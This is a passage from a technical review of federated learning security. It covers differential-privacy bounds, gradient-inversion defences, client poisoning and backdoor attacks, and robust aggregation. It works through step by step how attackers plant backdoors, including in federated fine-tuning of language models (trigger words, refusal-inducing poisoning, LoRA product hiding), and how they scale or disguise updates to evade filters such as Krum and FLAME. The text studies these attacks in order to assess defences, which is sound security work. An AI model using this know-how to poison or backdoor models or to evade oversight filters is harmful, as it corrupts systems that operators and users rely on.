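The new system also needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. It collects all the data before training starts, so it can spread each device's contributions evenly. In a run of 5,000 rounds for English, no device contributed more than three times, with at least 1,822 rounds between contributions. Under the older system, a device could contribute up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. To reach a ρ of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one would have needed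 9.54.

The best English model from the new system has a ρ of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the previous production model. Judging by Google's earlier conversions, these correspond to ε values of about 4 and 7.5. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed about the same. The operator can currently see which uploads are used in each round, and Google could lower ρ further by hiding this.

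### What a large epsilon is worth

Xu and Zhang call an ε of 1 strong and an ε of 10 reasonable. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that a value above 10 isn't enough on its own to count data as anonymous. The formula makes even 10 look generous. Suppose an attacker has to decide whether a record was in the training data, and the odds are even. If δ is zero, the attacker will be right with probability at most

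1 / (1 + e^−ε)

If a record is equally likely to have been in the training data or not, differential privacy limits an attacker's chance of guessing correctly to 52.5% for an ε of 0.1, 73% for an ε of 1 and 99.9% for an ε of 7. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the guarantee at 7 or more "essentially vacuous", but it also cites experiments in which the best known membership attacks failed against models with an ε of 8 or more.

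Part of the explanation is that ε is a poor summary of Gaussian noise. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of the people whose data was not used. For one image model, the limit calculated from ε and δ alone would let this attacker identify up to 99.95% of the people whose data was used. A full analysis of the same noise lowers that limit to 61%. They recommend reporting μ instead, which describes this kind of noise almost exactly.

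For Gboard's Gaussian noise, μ is √(2ρ), which gives 1.13 for the previous English model and 0.66 for the new one. An attacker with a 10% false-alarm rate could then identify at most 44% of participants in the previous model and 27% in the new one, compared with 10% by random guessing. Google's guarantees are considerably stronger than ε alone implies, since an ε of 4 would allow the attacker to identify up to 98%.

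Lowy and colleagues point to the attacker's knowledge as another reason. Differential privacy assumes an attacker who may know every record except one. They considered an attacker who knows only a pool of people, half of whom are in the dataset. They tested a simple private algorithm that chooses from a fixed list, using artificial data. For some pools, an ε of 7.5 gave as much protection as an ε of 0.1 gives in the worst case. They did not test neural networks, and the benefit shrank when the pool contained more unusual people, who may need the protection most.

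Critics object to relying on this gap. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that companies could use the label "differential privacy" to suggest a guarantee that a large ε doesn't provide. *Stolen Memories* (2019) found that the practical benefit disappeared in its own attacks when ε was too large, and noted that Apple had used values as high as 16.

Cyffers defends large values of ε with an example about emoji. Suppose a phone reports the user's favourite out of 3,790 emoji, and the report is correct 75% of the time. This gives an ε of 9.33, although the report is false only as often as an answer in the coin-flip survey. The user can still deny the report, but the example is less reassuring than it seems because the report reveals much more than a survey answer does. It raises an observer's confidence from 1 in 3,790 to 75%, whereas a survey answer raises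 it from 50% to 75%.

Cyffers argues more convincingly that failed attacks are a poor basis for long-term promises, because attacks improve. Attacks on text updates improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026, and a company can't recall a model already on millions of phones. A large ε is most defensible when the company also publishes the full privacy calculation, because the resulting bound also holds against future attacks.

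### Defences without a guarantee

Many defences alter updates without limiting what an attacker could learn in principle. Clients can send only the largest entries, hide some entries, or add noise without calculating the privacy loss. Such noise can work well against a particular attack, as it did in the November 2026 test on other clients' text, but that is weak evidence that it would work against other attacks.

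In *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (November 2026), Ren and Zhang tested seven defences, including their own, NODE. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10. Similarity is measured between the original and reconstructed pictures, where 1 means identical. IG is an older gradient-matching attack, and CI-Net is a newer one that uses a generative network.

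| Defence | Model accuracy | Similarity under IG | Similarity under CI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Removing 90% of entries | 89.7% | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| Dual gradient pruning | 89.5% | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Soteria | 89.2% | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Noise, lower level | 87.1% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Noise, higher level | 85.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| NODE | 90.3% | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Both pruning methods appear to protect very well against the IG attack but barely at all against CI-Net. Against Soteria, which hides part of the last layer's gradient, CI-Net reached a similarity of 0.96 on chest X-rays, slightly higher than with no defence.

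CI-Net wasn't designed to beat these defences. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and plans around it, can do even better. Feng and colleagues adapted their attack to dropout by searching for the switched-off neurons along with the text. An attacker facing Soteria could ignore the last layer and match the gradients of all the others. Ren and Zhang acknowledge that many defences struggle against adaptive attacks, but the five attacks in their comparison all predate NODE.

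NODE adds noise only at right angles to the gradient, so it doesn't change the useful component, which lies along the gradient. The client generates random noise, removes the part that points along the gradient, and scales the rest to keep the angle between the true and altered gradients constant. The version in the table uses a cosine of 0.2 for this angle, which makes the noise about 4.9 times as long as the gradient. A stronger version with a cosine of 0.1 reduced CI-Net's similarity to 0.08. Because the noise shrinks with the gradient, it does less harm late in training than noise of a fixed size.

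Ren and Zhang also claim that NODE gives the same differential privacy guarantee as ordinary noise if no example's gradient is longer than a fixed multiple of the average gradient's length. This condition can easily fail late in training, when the examples' gradients nearly cancel out but an unusual example still has a large one.

A more basic problem with the claim is that the fixed angle reveals the exact length of the true gradient. If the cosine is 0.2 and the client sends an update of length 5, the true gradient has length exactly 1. An attacker who suspects that the client trained on a certain batch can compute that batch's gradient and, if its length is 1.1, rule the batch out with certainty. Differential privacy forbids this kind of certainty, except with probability δ. NODE may still make pictures hard to reconstruct, since the length alone reveals little about them, but it doesn't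 provide the claimed guarantee.

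## How malicious clients poison the shared model

Operators have to protect the shared model from dishonest clients because the server can't see a client's data or how it trains. To poison the model, an attacker has to get control of some clients and make their updates change the model even after the server averages them with everyone else's.

### How an attacker gets control of clients

The easiest way is for one person to register and control many false identities, known as Sybils. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe this as no harder than signing up several fake clients that send nearly identical updates, and they cite a code example in which two Sybils badly corrupt a model. *XFED* (2026) adds that emulators and virtual machines let an attacker run many fake clients at low cost, unless the operator verifies them. One way to do so is device attestation, in which a phone proves that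 it is genuine and runs the genuine app. An emulator should fail this check unless the attacker finds a flaw in the attestation.

An attacker can also alter the app on real phones, which lets them send any update they like. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes what this would involve. The attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and root them (take full control of the operating system), rent access to phones that criminals have already infected, or hide malicious code in a popular app. They would then have to evade anti-malware software and SafetyNet, Android's attestation service at the time, and pay engineers to keep up with Google's frequent changes to the training code. Attestation makes this approach expensive, but a skilled attacker may still get past it.

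Attestation can't stop someone who feeds false data to a genuine phone and app. Gboard's new system shares this weakness.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

In data poisoning, the client follows the prescribed training procedure but uses corrupted data. The simplest version is label flipping, such as marking pictures of cats as dogs. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly.

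Data poisoning is weaker than writing a malicious update directly, because the update has to be one that some set of examples could produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but a client that writes its own update can report 1,000. However, data poisoning doesn't require breaking into the device, so an attacker can probably do it on more clients.

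The attacker also has to choose a goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that this can go unnoticed, because an operator whose model reaches 80% may never find out that 85% was possible. A backdoor leaves normal accuracy alone and changes the model's answer only on inputs the attacker chose. Some backdoors respond to an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels added to a picture. Semantic backdoors respond to ordinary features, so the attacker doesn't need access to anyone's camera or keyboard to set them off. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes one that made a model classify green cars as birds and another that made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

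Poisoning data alone can produce a weak backdoor. In an experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, ten clients trained only the last layer of a model, and the malicious clients added a pixel trigger to their sketches. The attack success rate was 21.9% with 30% of clients malicious and only 54.7% with all of them malicious.

### Model replacement

Averaging dilutes a malicious update. If the server gives equal weight to updates from m clients, each client's change reaches the global model at 1/m of its size. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how an attacker can cancel this dilution.

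Let w be the current value of a parameter and x the value the attacker wants. The server computes

w′ = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ) / m

If the attacker is client m, it sets w′ equal to x and solves for its own change:

Δₘ = m(x − w) − (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ₋₁)

The attacker doesn't know the other clients' changes. But late in training the model has already learned what the clients have in common, so their remaining changes point in different directions and mostly cancel out. The attacker can therefore ignore them and send

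Δₘ ≈ m(x − w)

A malicious client can train a backdoored copy of the global model, subtract the global model from it, and multiply the difference by the number of clients in the round.

Suppose the server averages the changes sent by ten clients, a weight is currently 1.0, and an attacker controlling one client wants it to be 1.5. The average change must be 0.5, so the attacker multiplies that by ten and sends +5.0. If the other nine clients send zero, the new weight is 1.5. If their changes add up to 0.4, the new weight is 1.54, which is probably close enough. An attacker that doesn't know how many clients take part can raise the multiplier each round until the backdoor appears.

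An attacker can also exploit FedAvg's weighting by overstating how many training examples it has. If nine honest clients report 100 examples each and the attacker claims 8,100, its update counts for 90% of the average. An ordinary-looking change of +0.5 then moves the model weight to 1.45.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on a word predictor, with about 83,000 Reddit users as clients and 100 of them taking part in each round. A single malicious update raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor sentence to almost 100%, with no visible effect on its normal accuracy. One update could also plant ten backdoors at once, each of which worked at least 90% of the time, and normal accuracy fell by less than 1%.

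In another experiment, the server chose clients at random over 100 rounds. Controlling 8 of the 80,000 clients was enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Data poisoning needed far more clients, but the paper gives inconsistent figures: 400 in one place and 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in another.

### Attacks that look like honest updates

A change of +5.0 stands out if honest clients send changes of around 0.1. A server that can see individual updates could reject it or scale it down, so attackers have looked for ways to stay within the normal range.

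The simplest is to scale the update only as far as the server allows. If the server in the example accepts changes of up to 2.0, the attacker sends +2.0 and moves the weight to 1.2. It then needs more rounds, or more clients, to get to 1.5. Against a more elaborate detector, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had the attacker train its model to minimise

α × (error on normal and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (anomaly score)

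where the anomaly score is whatever the server's detector measures, and α sets how much the attacker cares about the backdoor compared with staying hidden. This assumes that the attacker knows which detector the server uses.

The choice of backdoor also affects how long the malicious update must be. Planting "pasta from Astoria is delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Ending the sentence with the more common word "amazing" reduced the length to 37.3, while the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Changing "is" to the less common "tastes" reduced it to 26.7. The easiest backdoor to hide therefore has an unusual beginning and a common ending. Edge-case attacks similarly target inputs that honest clients rarely have, so few honest updates counteract the planted answer.

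*A Little Is Enough* (2019) took a different approach, in which several malicious clients each make a small change. As Shejwalkar and colleagues describe it, the attackers estimate the average and the standard deviation of honest updates for every parameter, and then all submit

average + z × standard deviation

where z is a small number that depends on how many clients they control. Suppose honest changes to a parameter average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04. With z = 1, the attackers send 0.14. If they control two clients out of ten, the overall average rises only from 0.10 to 0.108, but the same thing happens to every parameter in every round that they join. A server could reject everything above 0.14, but if honest changes follow a bell curve, it would also reject about 16% of honest clients.

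### Splitting a trigger among several clients

In 2020, Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack, in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger. They used four pieces, such as four short bars in the corner of a picture, and the finished model responded to the whole trigger. They reported that this backdoor was stronger, lasted longer and was harder to detect than one from a single attacker with the whole trigger. Many papers have since built on the idea.

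That comparison changed two things at once, because the split attack also had four attackers instead of one. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, published in November, reviewed 19 studies of distributed backdoors. None of them compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole one, so Lian and colleagues ran the comparison themselves. They simulated 100 clients, with ten in each round, and tested three arrangements:

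| Attackers | What each one trains on |
|---|---|
| One | The whole trigger |
| Four | The whole trigger |
| Four | One piece each |

Most of the gain in attack success came from adding attackers. Going from one attacker to four, each using the whole trigger, raised the attack success rate by an average of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset and model. Splitting the trigger among those four attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions could tune their training equally.

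They also recreated the 2020 setting, in which attackers inject scaled updates one after another. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, the split attack succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than one attacker who injected once, which matches the original claim. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger beat that single attacker by 22.8 points. One attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four attackers.

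On CIFAR-10, splitting raised the success rate after 100 honest rounds by 16.6 points when the bars were in the four corners of the picture, but lowered it by 9.6 points when they were close together. Lian and colleagues don't know whether the distance between the bars or their position caused the difference. They added the corner tests after seeing their main results and repeated each only five times, so I would put less weight on this finding than on the effect of extra attackers. All the tests used patches on pictures, so they don't show whether splitting helps with text.

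When attackers trained the model on split triggers, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% when they trained it on the whole trigger. An investigator who finds a split-trigger backdoor should therefore test each piece separately.

### How long a backdoor survives

After the attacker leaves, honest updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. How fast this happens depends partly on when the attacker planted it. In a run of 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, because honest updates were still large and pushed the model in a common direction. Backdoors planted after about round 1,000 tended to last much longer.

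How long a backdoor lasts also depends on how often honest clients change the same parameters. In the word predictor, the embedding table held 94% of the parameters, and a client changed only the rows for words in its own text. Honest clients therefore rarely overwrote a backdoor tied to rare words. Even a weak backdoor, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds after a single malicious update. Among the picture backdoors, the one for green cars faded faster than the one for cars in front of striped walls, possibly because honest clients had more pictures resembling green cars.

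Attackers can design backdoors to last after they leave. Neurotoxin, from 2022, concentrates the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. Lian and colleagues' adaptation of it did worse than an ordinary single attacker, though they warn that their version may be weaker than the original. Among the results they collected from other papers, an attack with 14 malicious clients still had a success rate of 99.5% on handwritten digits after 120 rounds with only honest clients, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on traffic signs. But 12 of the 19 studies never measured what happened after the attackers left.

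Google trained its Japanese keyboard model for 3,000 rounds, so a backdoor that lasts a hundred rounds might well be gone by the end of such a run if it is planted early. However, it only has to last until the company releases the model, because the released copy stops learning and nothing overwrites the backdoor until the company replaces the model. Attackers would do best to poison the final rounds, but they can't choose when the server selects their devices.

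### Poisoning language models during fine-tuning

*FedGraph* (October 2026) describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning of language models as underexplored. Existing experiments mostly use few clients and high poisoning rates, but they suggest that the problem carries over from smaller models.

The attacker may not need to control any clients. Institutions often fine-tune on public or crowdsourced text, so an attacker can plant examples there for honest clients to download. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this with ten honest clients that trained LoRA adapters for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on trivia questions. Some of the questions contained a trigger, either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a meaningless string such as "tq", and were paired with the attacker's answer.

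With 10% of each client's data poisoned, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. With 2%, it was still above 70%, and accuracy on normal questions barely changed.

The attack worked much better when the poisoned data was spread across more clients. With 10% of the examples poisoned at each affected client, the success rate was below 1% when one client in ten was affected and above 60% when four in ten were. Poisoning 4% of all the data in this second case still seems to have worked no better than poisoning 2% spread evenly over every client. A contaminated public dataset that every client uses is therefore more dangerous than contaminated data at one careless hospital.

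Two of the three defences that Zhao and colleagues tested kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients had poisoned data. Both failed when affected clients were the majority, as you would expect from methods that look for outliers. Their conclusion that existing defences are "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat therefore overstates their results.

Other attacks change which requests the model will answer. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained on refusals about a chosen topic, and the combined model then refused to discuss it. An operator could easily mistake this for ordinary caution. When 20% of clients were malicious, the model became less helpful and less safe overall, which would make the attack easier to notice. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that malicious clients can also make a model less cautious. When they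 made up 20% of clients, a federated Llama 3.1 8B model produced noticeably more harmful content.

Attackers can use LoRA to hide malicious updates. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that clients send LoRA's two thin tables separately and that common systems never check their product. Suppose each table has a single entry, and honest clients send pairs such as (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2), each with a product of 0.2. A malicious client that sends (2, 2) stays within the normal range for both tables, but its product is 4, which is 20 times the honest value.

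### Whether these attacks are realistic

Many poisoning papers assume that the attacker controls 20% or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this makes little sense for phones. Gboard had about a billion installations, so even 25% would be 250 million phones. An attacker with that much access could probably make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer who could reach a tenth of all phones could probably control the server too. The researchers suggested that a realistic attacker could corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of clients, or craft updates on at most 0.01%.

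With such small shares, untargeted attacks did limited damage even to plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, crafted updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9%, and corrupted data on 0.1% reduced it to 85.1%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the paper's introduction reports that crafted updates reduced accuracy by 10 points, while its results section reports about 2. When the server also limited the length of each update, attacks at realistic shares reduced accuracy by at most about 1 point on all three datasets tested.

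Shejwalkar and colleagues say plain averaging is robust because the way servers choose clients leaves most rounds without a malicious one. This was true of their simulations, which had 25 to 50 clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and a round has 50, about one round in 200 includes a malicious client. But Google's rounds for the Japanese model had 6,500 phones, so at the same rate nearly half of those rounds would include a malicious client. Large rounds therefore need a limit on the length of updates, which Gboard's privacy training already applies.

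Percentages also make attacks on small groups look harder than they are. For a model trained on a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at $25 each. Google's model for Portuguese in Portugal drew on about 830,000 devices, so 0.01% is 83 phones, or roughly $2,100. Getting past attestation would cost extra, but I don't think the hardware price would deter anyone who seriously wanted to influence that model.

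The paper also left out backdoors, which may need a smaller share of malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment used 8 malicious clients out of 80,000, or 0.01%. But that model had no defences, and a limit on the length of updates would have weakened the attack considerably.

*BadSampler* (2024) accepted the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed and tested a new attack within them. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, objected that average accuracy hides harm to particular clients. In their attack, all the malicious clients receive the same backdoored model and send updates that pull the global model towards it. Honest clients' updates point in different directions because their data differ, so a few updates that all point the same way have a large effect. When 0.5% of clients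 were malicious, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest clients, despite defences. Clients whose data resembled the attackers' were most at risk. The objection to relying on averages is fair, but 0.5% is 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed for crafted updates.

In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are mostly sceptical that these attacks work in real deployments. They point out that many attacks assume a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, although servers choose clients at random. If a server picks 10 clients out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to be 99% certain of having at least four in a round. When the researchers re-ran published attacks with random selection, uneven data and unreliable connections, several became much less effective or visibly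 reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. Even in these tests, the attackers controlled 1 to 10% of clients, which is a high share for a network of phones.

One study found that 11 of 14 federated learning platforms listed no defence against poisoning. The attacks may be weaker than many papers suggest, but many systems would simply average malicious updates with the rest.

The table compares the shares of malicious clients behind some of these results.

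| Source | Malicious clients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 0.01%, crafted updates | 50% average backdoor accuracy, no defences |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 0.01%, crafted updates | 3.7 points of accuracy lost on CIFAR-10, no defences |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues | 0.1%, corrupted data | 1.5 points lost on CIFAR-10, no defences |
| Lai and colleagues | 0.5%, crafted updates | Over 70% backdoor success on 15% of honest clients, with defences |
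| Perifanis and Pavlidis | 30%, corrupted data | 21.9% backdoor success, no defences |

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider crafted updates unlikely when the clients are institutions such as hospitals and banks, which sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would risk prosecution. An attacker would also have to stay inside the institution's systems for much of the training, whereas a data thief can leave after copying the data. I find this argument persuasive for attacks by the institutions themselves, but less so for attacks by intruders or dishonest employees. In a network of four hospitals, an attacker who compromises one controls 25% of the clients, and the server selects that hospital in every round.

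None of the experiments above attacked a deployed system, so they show what an attacker could do under stated conditions but not whether anyone has done it. A lack of reported attacks wouldn't mean that none have happened, because an operator that uses secure aggregation and keeps no individual updates could release a backdoored model without noticing.

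## How servers filter out harmful updates

A server that can read every update can compare them before it changes the global model. It can reject or shrink updates that look suspicious, or use robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme values. All these methods rely on assumptions about how much honest clients' updates differ from one another, which can be a lot.

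FedAvg offers no protection against harmful updates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) used the same algebra as model replacement to prove that no fixed weighted average withstands even one malicious client. In this literature, "Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose five clients report changes of 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.15 and 5.00 to one parameter, and the server averages them with equal weight. The average is 5.55 / 5 = 1.11, more than five times the largest of the first four changes.

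To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one. Here the sorted values are 0.10, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 5.00, so the median is 0.15. Replacing the attacker's 5.00 with any larger value would not change the median.

The trimmed mean also works on one parameter at a time. The server removes the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, the average is (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.15. k must be at least the number of malicious clients, which the server usually doesn't know.

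Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates and keeps one. Two attackers working together can defeat a simpler rule that keeps the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an extreme update that drags the centre of the group far away, and the other sends an update at the new centre, which the rule then selects.

Krum therefore ignores distant updates. If a round has m clients and at most f of them are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then uses the update with the lowest total as the change for the whole round. In the example, f = 1, so the server counts two neighbours for each update. Each update of 0.10 scores 0² + 0.05² = 0.0025, the update of 0.20 scores 0.0125, and the attacker's update scores about 46.6, so Krum picks 0.10.

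Krum keeps only the lowest-scoring update, which wastes most of the honest clients' work, so a variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. Krum is also slow for large groups because the server compares every pair of updates, and a round of 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs.

A simpler method is for the server to clip updates that exceed a length limit, as it does for differential privacy, and then average all the updates. With a limit of 0.15, both 5.00 and 0.20 become 0.15, and the average is 0.13. The attacker's update still counts toward the average, but with no more weight than any other client's.

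### When the outlier is honest

Now suppose the fifth client is honest and sends 0.90 because its user types in a rare dialect.

| Rule | Result with 5.00 from an attacker | Result with 0.90 from an honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Median | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Krum, f = 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average with a length limit of 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

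Every protective rule gives the same result in both cases. The median and the trimmed mean use only the fact that the fifth value is the highest, not how high it is. Krum drops it, and the length limit cuts it from 0.90 to 0.15. The average of the five honest changes is 0.29, so under these rules the model moves about half as far as it should, or less. If this happens in every round, the model may never learn the dialect.

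A higher limit or a smaller k would let the honest client through, but would also let through an attacker who sends 0.90.

### What the guarantees assume

Most of these rules need an honest majority. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < m, so a round of 20 clients can include at most eight malicious ones. The majority has to hold in each round, not just among all registered clients. If 30% of a large pool are malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, attackers make up at least half the round about 15% of the time.

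The guarantees also assume that honest clients have similar data. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed the median and the trimmed mean for clients whose examples all come from the same distribution. Leaving out constants and slowly growing terms, the trimmed mean's error is

α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where α is the malicious share of clients, n is the number of examples per client and m is the number of clients. With 100 clients, 400 examples each and 10% malicious, both terms equal 0.005. Recruiting more clients shrinks only the second term if the malicious share stays the same. The first term shrinks only with fewer attackers or more data per client. Yin and colleagues also proved that, for a standard class of well-behaved loss functions, no rule can do fundamentally better, so attackers always keep some influence.

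An honest majority may not be enough to protect the model when honest updates vary widely. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two malicious ones of −4 and −2. The honest average is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so a server that uses the median moves the model in the wrong direction.

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) puts a number on this dependence for a slightly modified Krum. The squared distance between Krum's choice and the honest average is at most κ times the variance of the honest updates, with

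κ = 6 × (1 + f / (m − 2f))

For 20 clients, κ is 6 if the server allows for no attackers and 18 if it allows for eight. The variance also grows as clients' data become less alike, so the guarantee is weakest when the data differ widely and the server allows for many attackers.

Rules that treat each parameter separately are less accurate on large models, because small errors in millions of parameters add up. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) points out that, without Yin and colleagues' stronger assumptions about the gradients, the error of the median and the trimmed mean can exceed the best achievable by a factor of √d, where d is the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, that factor is 1,000.

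### Trusted examples, clusters and past rounds

A server with some reliable data doesn't have to depend on the majority of clients. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the operator collect a small clean dataset of perhaps 100 examples. In each round, the server trains on this dataset and uses the resulting update as a reference. It gives every client a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the server's, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales the clients' updates to the length of the server's and averages them, weighted by trust score.

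Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (1, 0). A client that sends (2, 0) gets a score of 1, and the server shortens its update to (1, 0). A client that sends (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.6. An attacker that sends (−5, 0) gets zero. The result is

(1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)) / 1.6 = (0.85, 0.30)

A client that sends (0, 3) also gets zero, because its update is at right angles to the server's. The client may well be honest and have data on something the trusted examples don't cover.

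Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attack designed to defeat it. With 60% of clients malicious, a digit-recognition model trained with FLTrust had an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging with no attack. An attack tailored to Krum raised the error of a model trained with Krum from 10% to 90%. However, the attack on FLTrust tried to reduce overall accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. FLTrust's mathematical guarantee holds for any number of malicious clients, but only if the clients' data and the trusted data come from the same distribution.

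Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, combined several methods that need no trusted data:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of submissions, looks for one dense cluster containing more than half of them, and discards the rest.
2. It finds the median length of all the updates, including the discarded ones, and shortens any longer update in the cluster to that length.
3. It averages the cluster, with equal weight for each client.
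4. It adds random noise in proportion to the median length.

Scaling an update doesn't change its angle, so FLAME's first step can still catch a strongly trained backdoor. The second step limits the size of boosted updates that point in a normal direction, and the noise is meant to remove any weak backdoor that remains. Some earlier filters always split clients into two groups and discarded the smaller one, which excluded honest clients even when nobody was attacking. FLAME avoids the forced split, but it can still exclude almost half the clients in a round. Nguyen and colleagues proved only for linear models that enough noise removes backdoors, and relied on experiments for neural networks.

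FLDetector, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, compares each client with its own past. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, explain that it predicts a client's next submission using the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. For a single parameter, the prediction is

expected gradient = previous gradient + Hessian × change in the global model

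If a client's last gradient was 0.30, the Hessian is 2 and the parameter has since moved by −0.10, the server predicts a new gradient of 0.10. A submitted gradient of 0.12 is close to this prediction, but 0.90 is far from it. The server then checks whether the clients' prediction errors form more than one cluster. If they do, it divides the clients into two groups and treats the group with the larger prediction errors as malicious.

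In principle this is fairer to an honest client with rare data, whose updates may be unusual but consistent from round to round. But a consistent attacker may also pass, and FLDetector missed some attacks in later forensic experiments. The method also needs each client to return often enough to build a history, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

### How attackers stay within a rule's tolerance

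An attacker who knows the rule can look for the most harmful update that will still pass. In the Krum example, suppose the attacker knows the four honest values and sends 0.19 instead of 5.00. Its nearest neighbours are 0.20 and 0.15, so its score is 0.01² + 0.04² = 0.0017. This is lower than the 0.0025 scored by the clients that sent 0.10, so Krum selects the attacker's update. The model moves by 0.19, although the honest average is about 0.14.

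Having many parameters helps the attacker. Suppose honest clients' changes to each of a million parameters vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.04. A typical honest update is then 0.04 × √1,000,000 = 40 away from the average. An attacker who shifts every parameter by 0.02 from the average is only 20 away, closer than any honest client. *A Little Is Enough* used small, coordinated shifts like these to defeat Krum. The attack needs only one client to submit the shifted update, because Krum uses only one update.

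*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a similar failure in an experiment with ten clients, one of them malicious. The attacker trained its update both to cause a chosen error and to look normal. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the model learned the chosen error while performing well on other inputs.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against a much stronger attacker, one that knows the server's rule and settings and sees every honest update in the round before submitting its own. Few real attackers would have this much information, but a defence that withstands this one should also withstand weaker ones.

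The attacker adapts to each defence. Against a length limit, it scales its update to exactly the permitted length. Against Krum, it sends a mixture

α × (malicious update) + (1 − α) × (average honest update)

and searches for the largest α that Krum still selects. Against FLAME, it trains its clients to plant the backdoor while keeping a small angle to the accepted cluster and making their updates long enough to use the full length allowed.

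In the main tests, 20 clients trained an image model on CIFAR-10. One malicious client was enough to break Krum or a length limit, and two were enough to break FLAME. Fenaux and colleagues also designed attacks on six other defences but didn't run them, so their claim to have broken all 13 defences they discuss is based partly on reasoning rather than tests.

### Fine-tuning after the filter

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by how far a malicious update deviates from the average of the honest updates. Filters stop large deviations but let small ones through. Further training on clean data can erase a weakly planted backdoor, but not a strong one without damaging the model. They therefore combined the two, so that an attacker who stays close enough to the honest updates to pass the filter should only manage to plant a backdoor weak enough for the extra training to remove.

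The server needs a clean dataset for this method. In the CIFAR-10 tests, this dataset had 2,000 images, which was 4% of the total and slightly fewer than the average client held. The server clipped its gradients during fine-tuning because the method was unstable without clipping.

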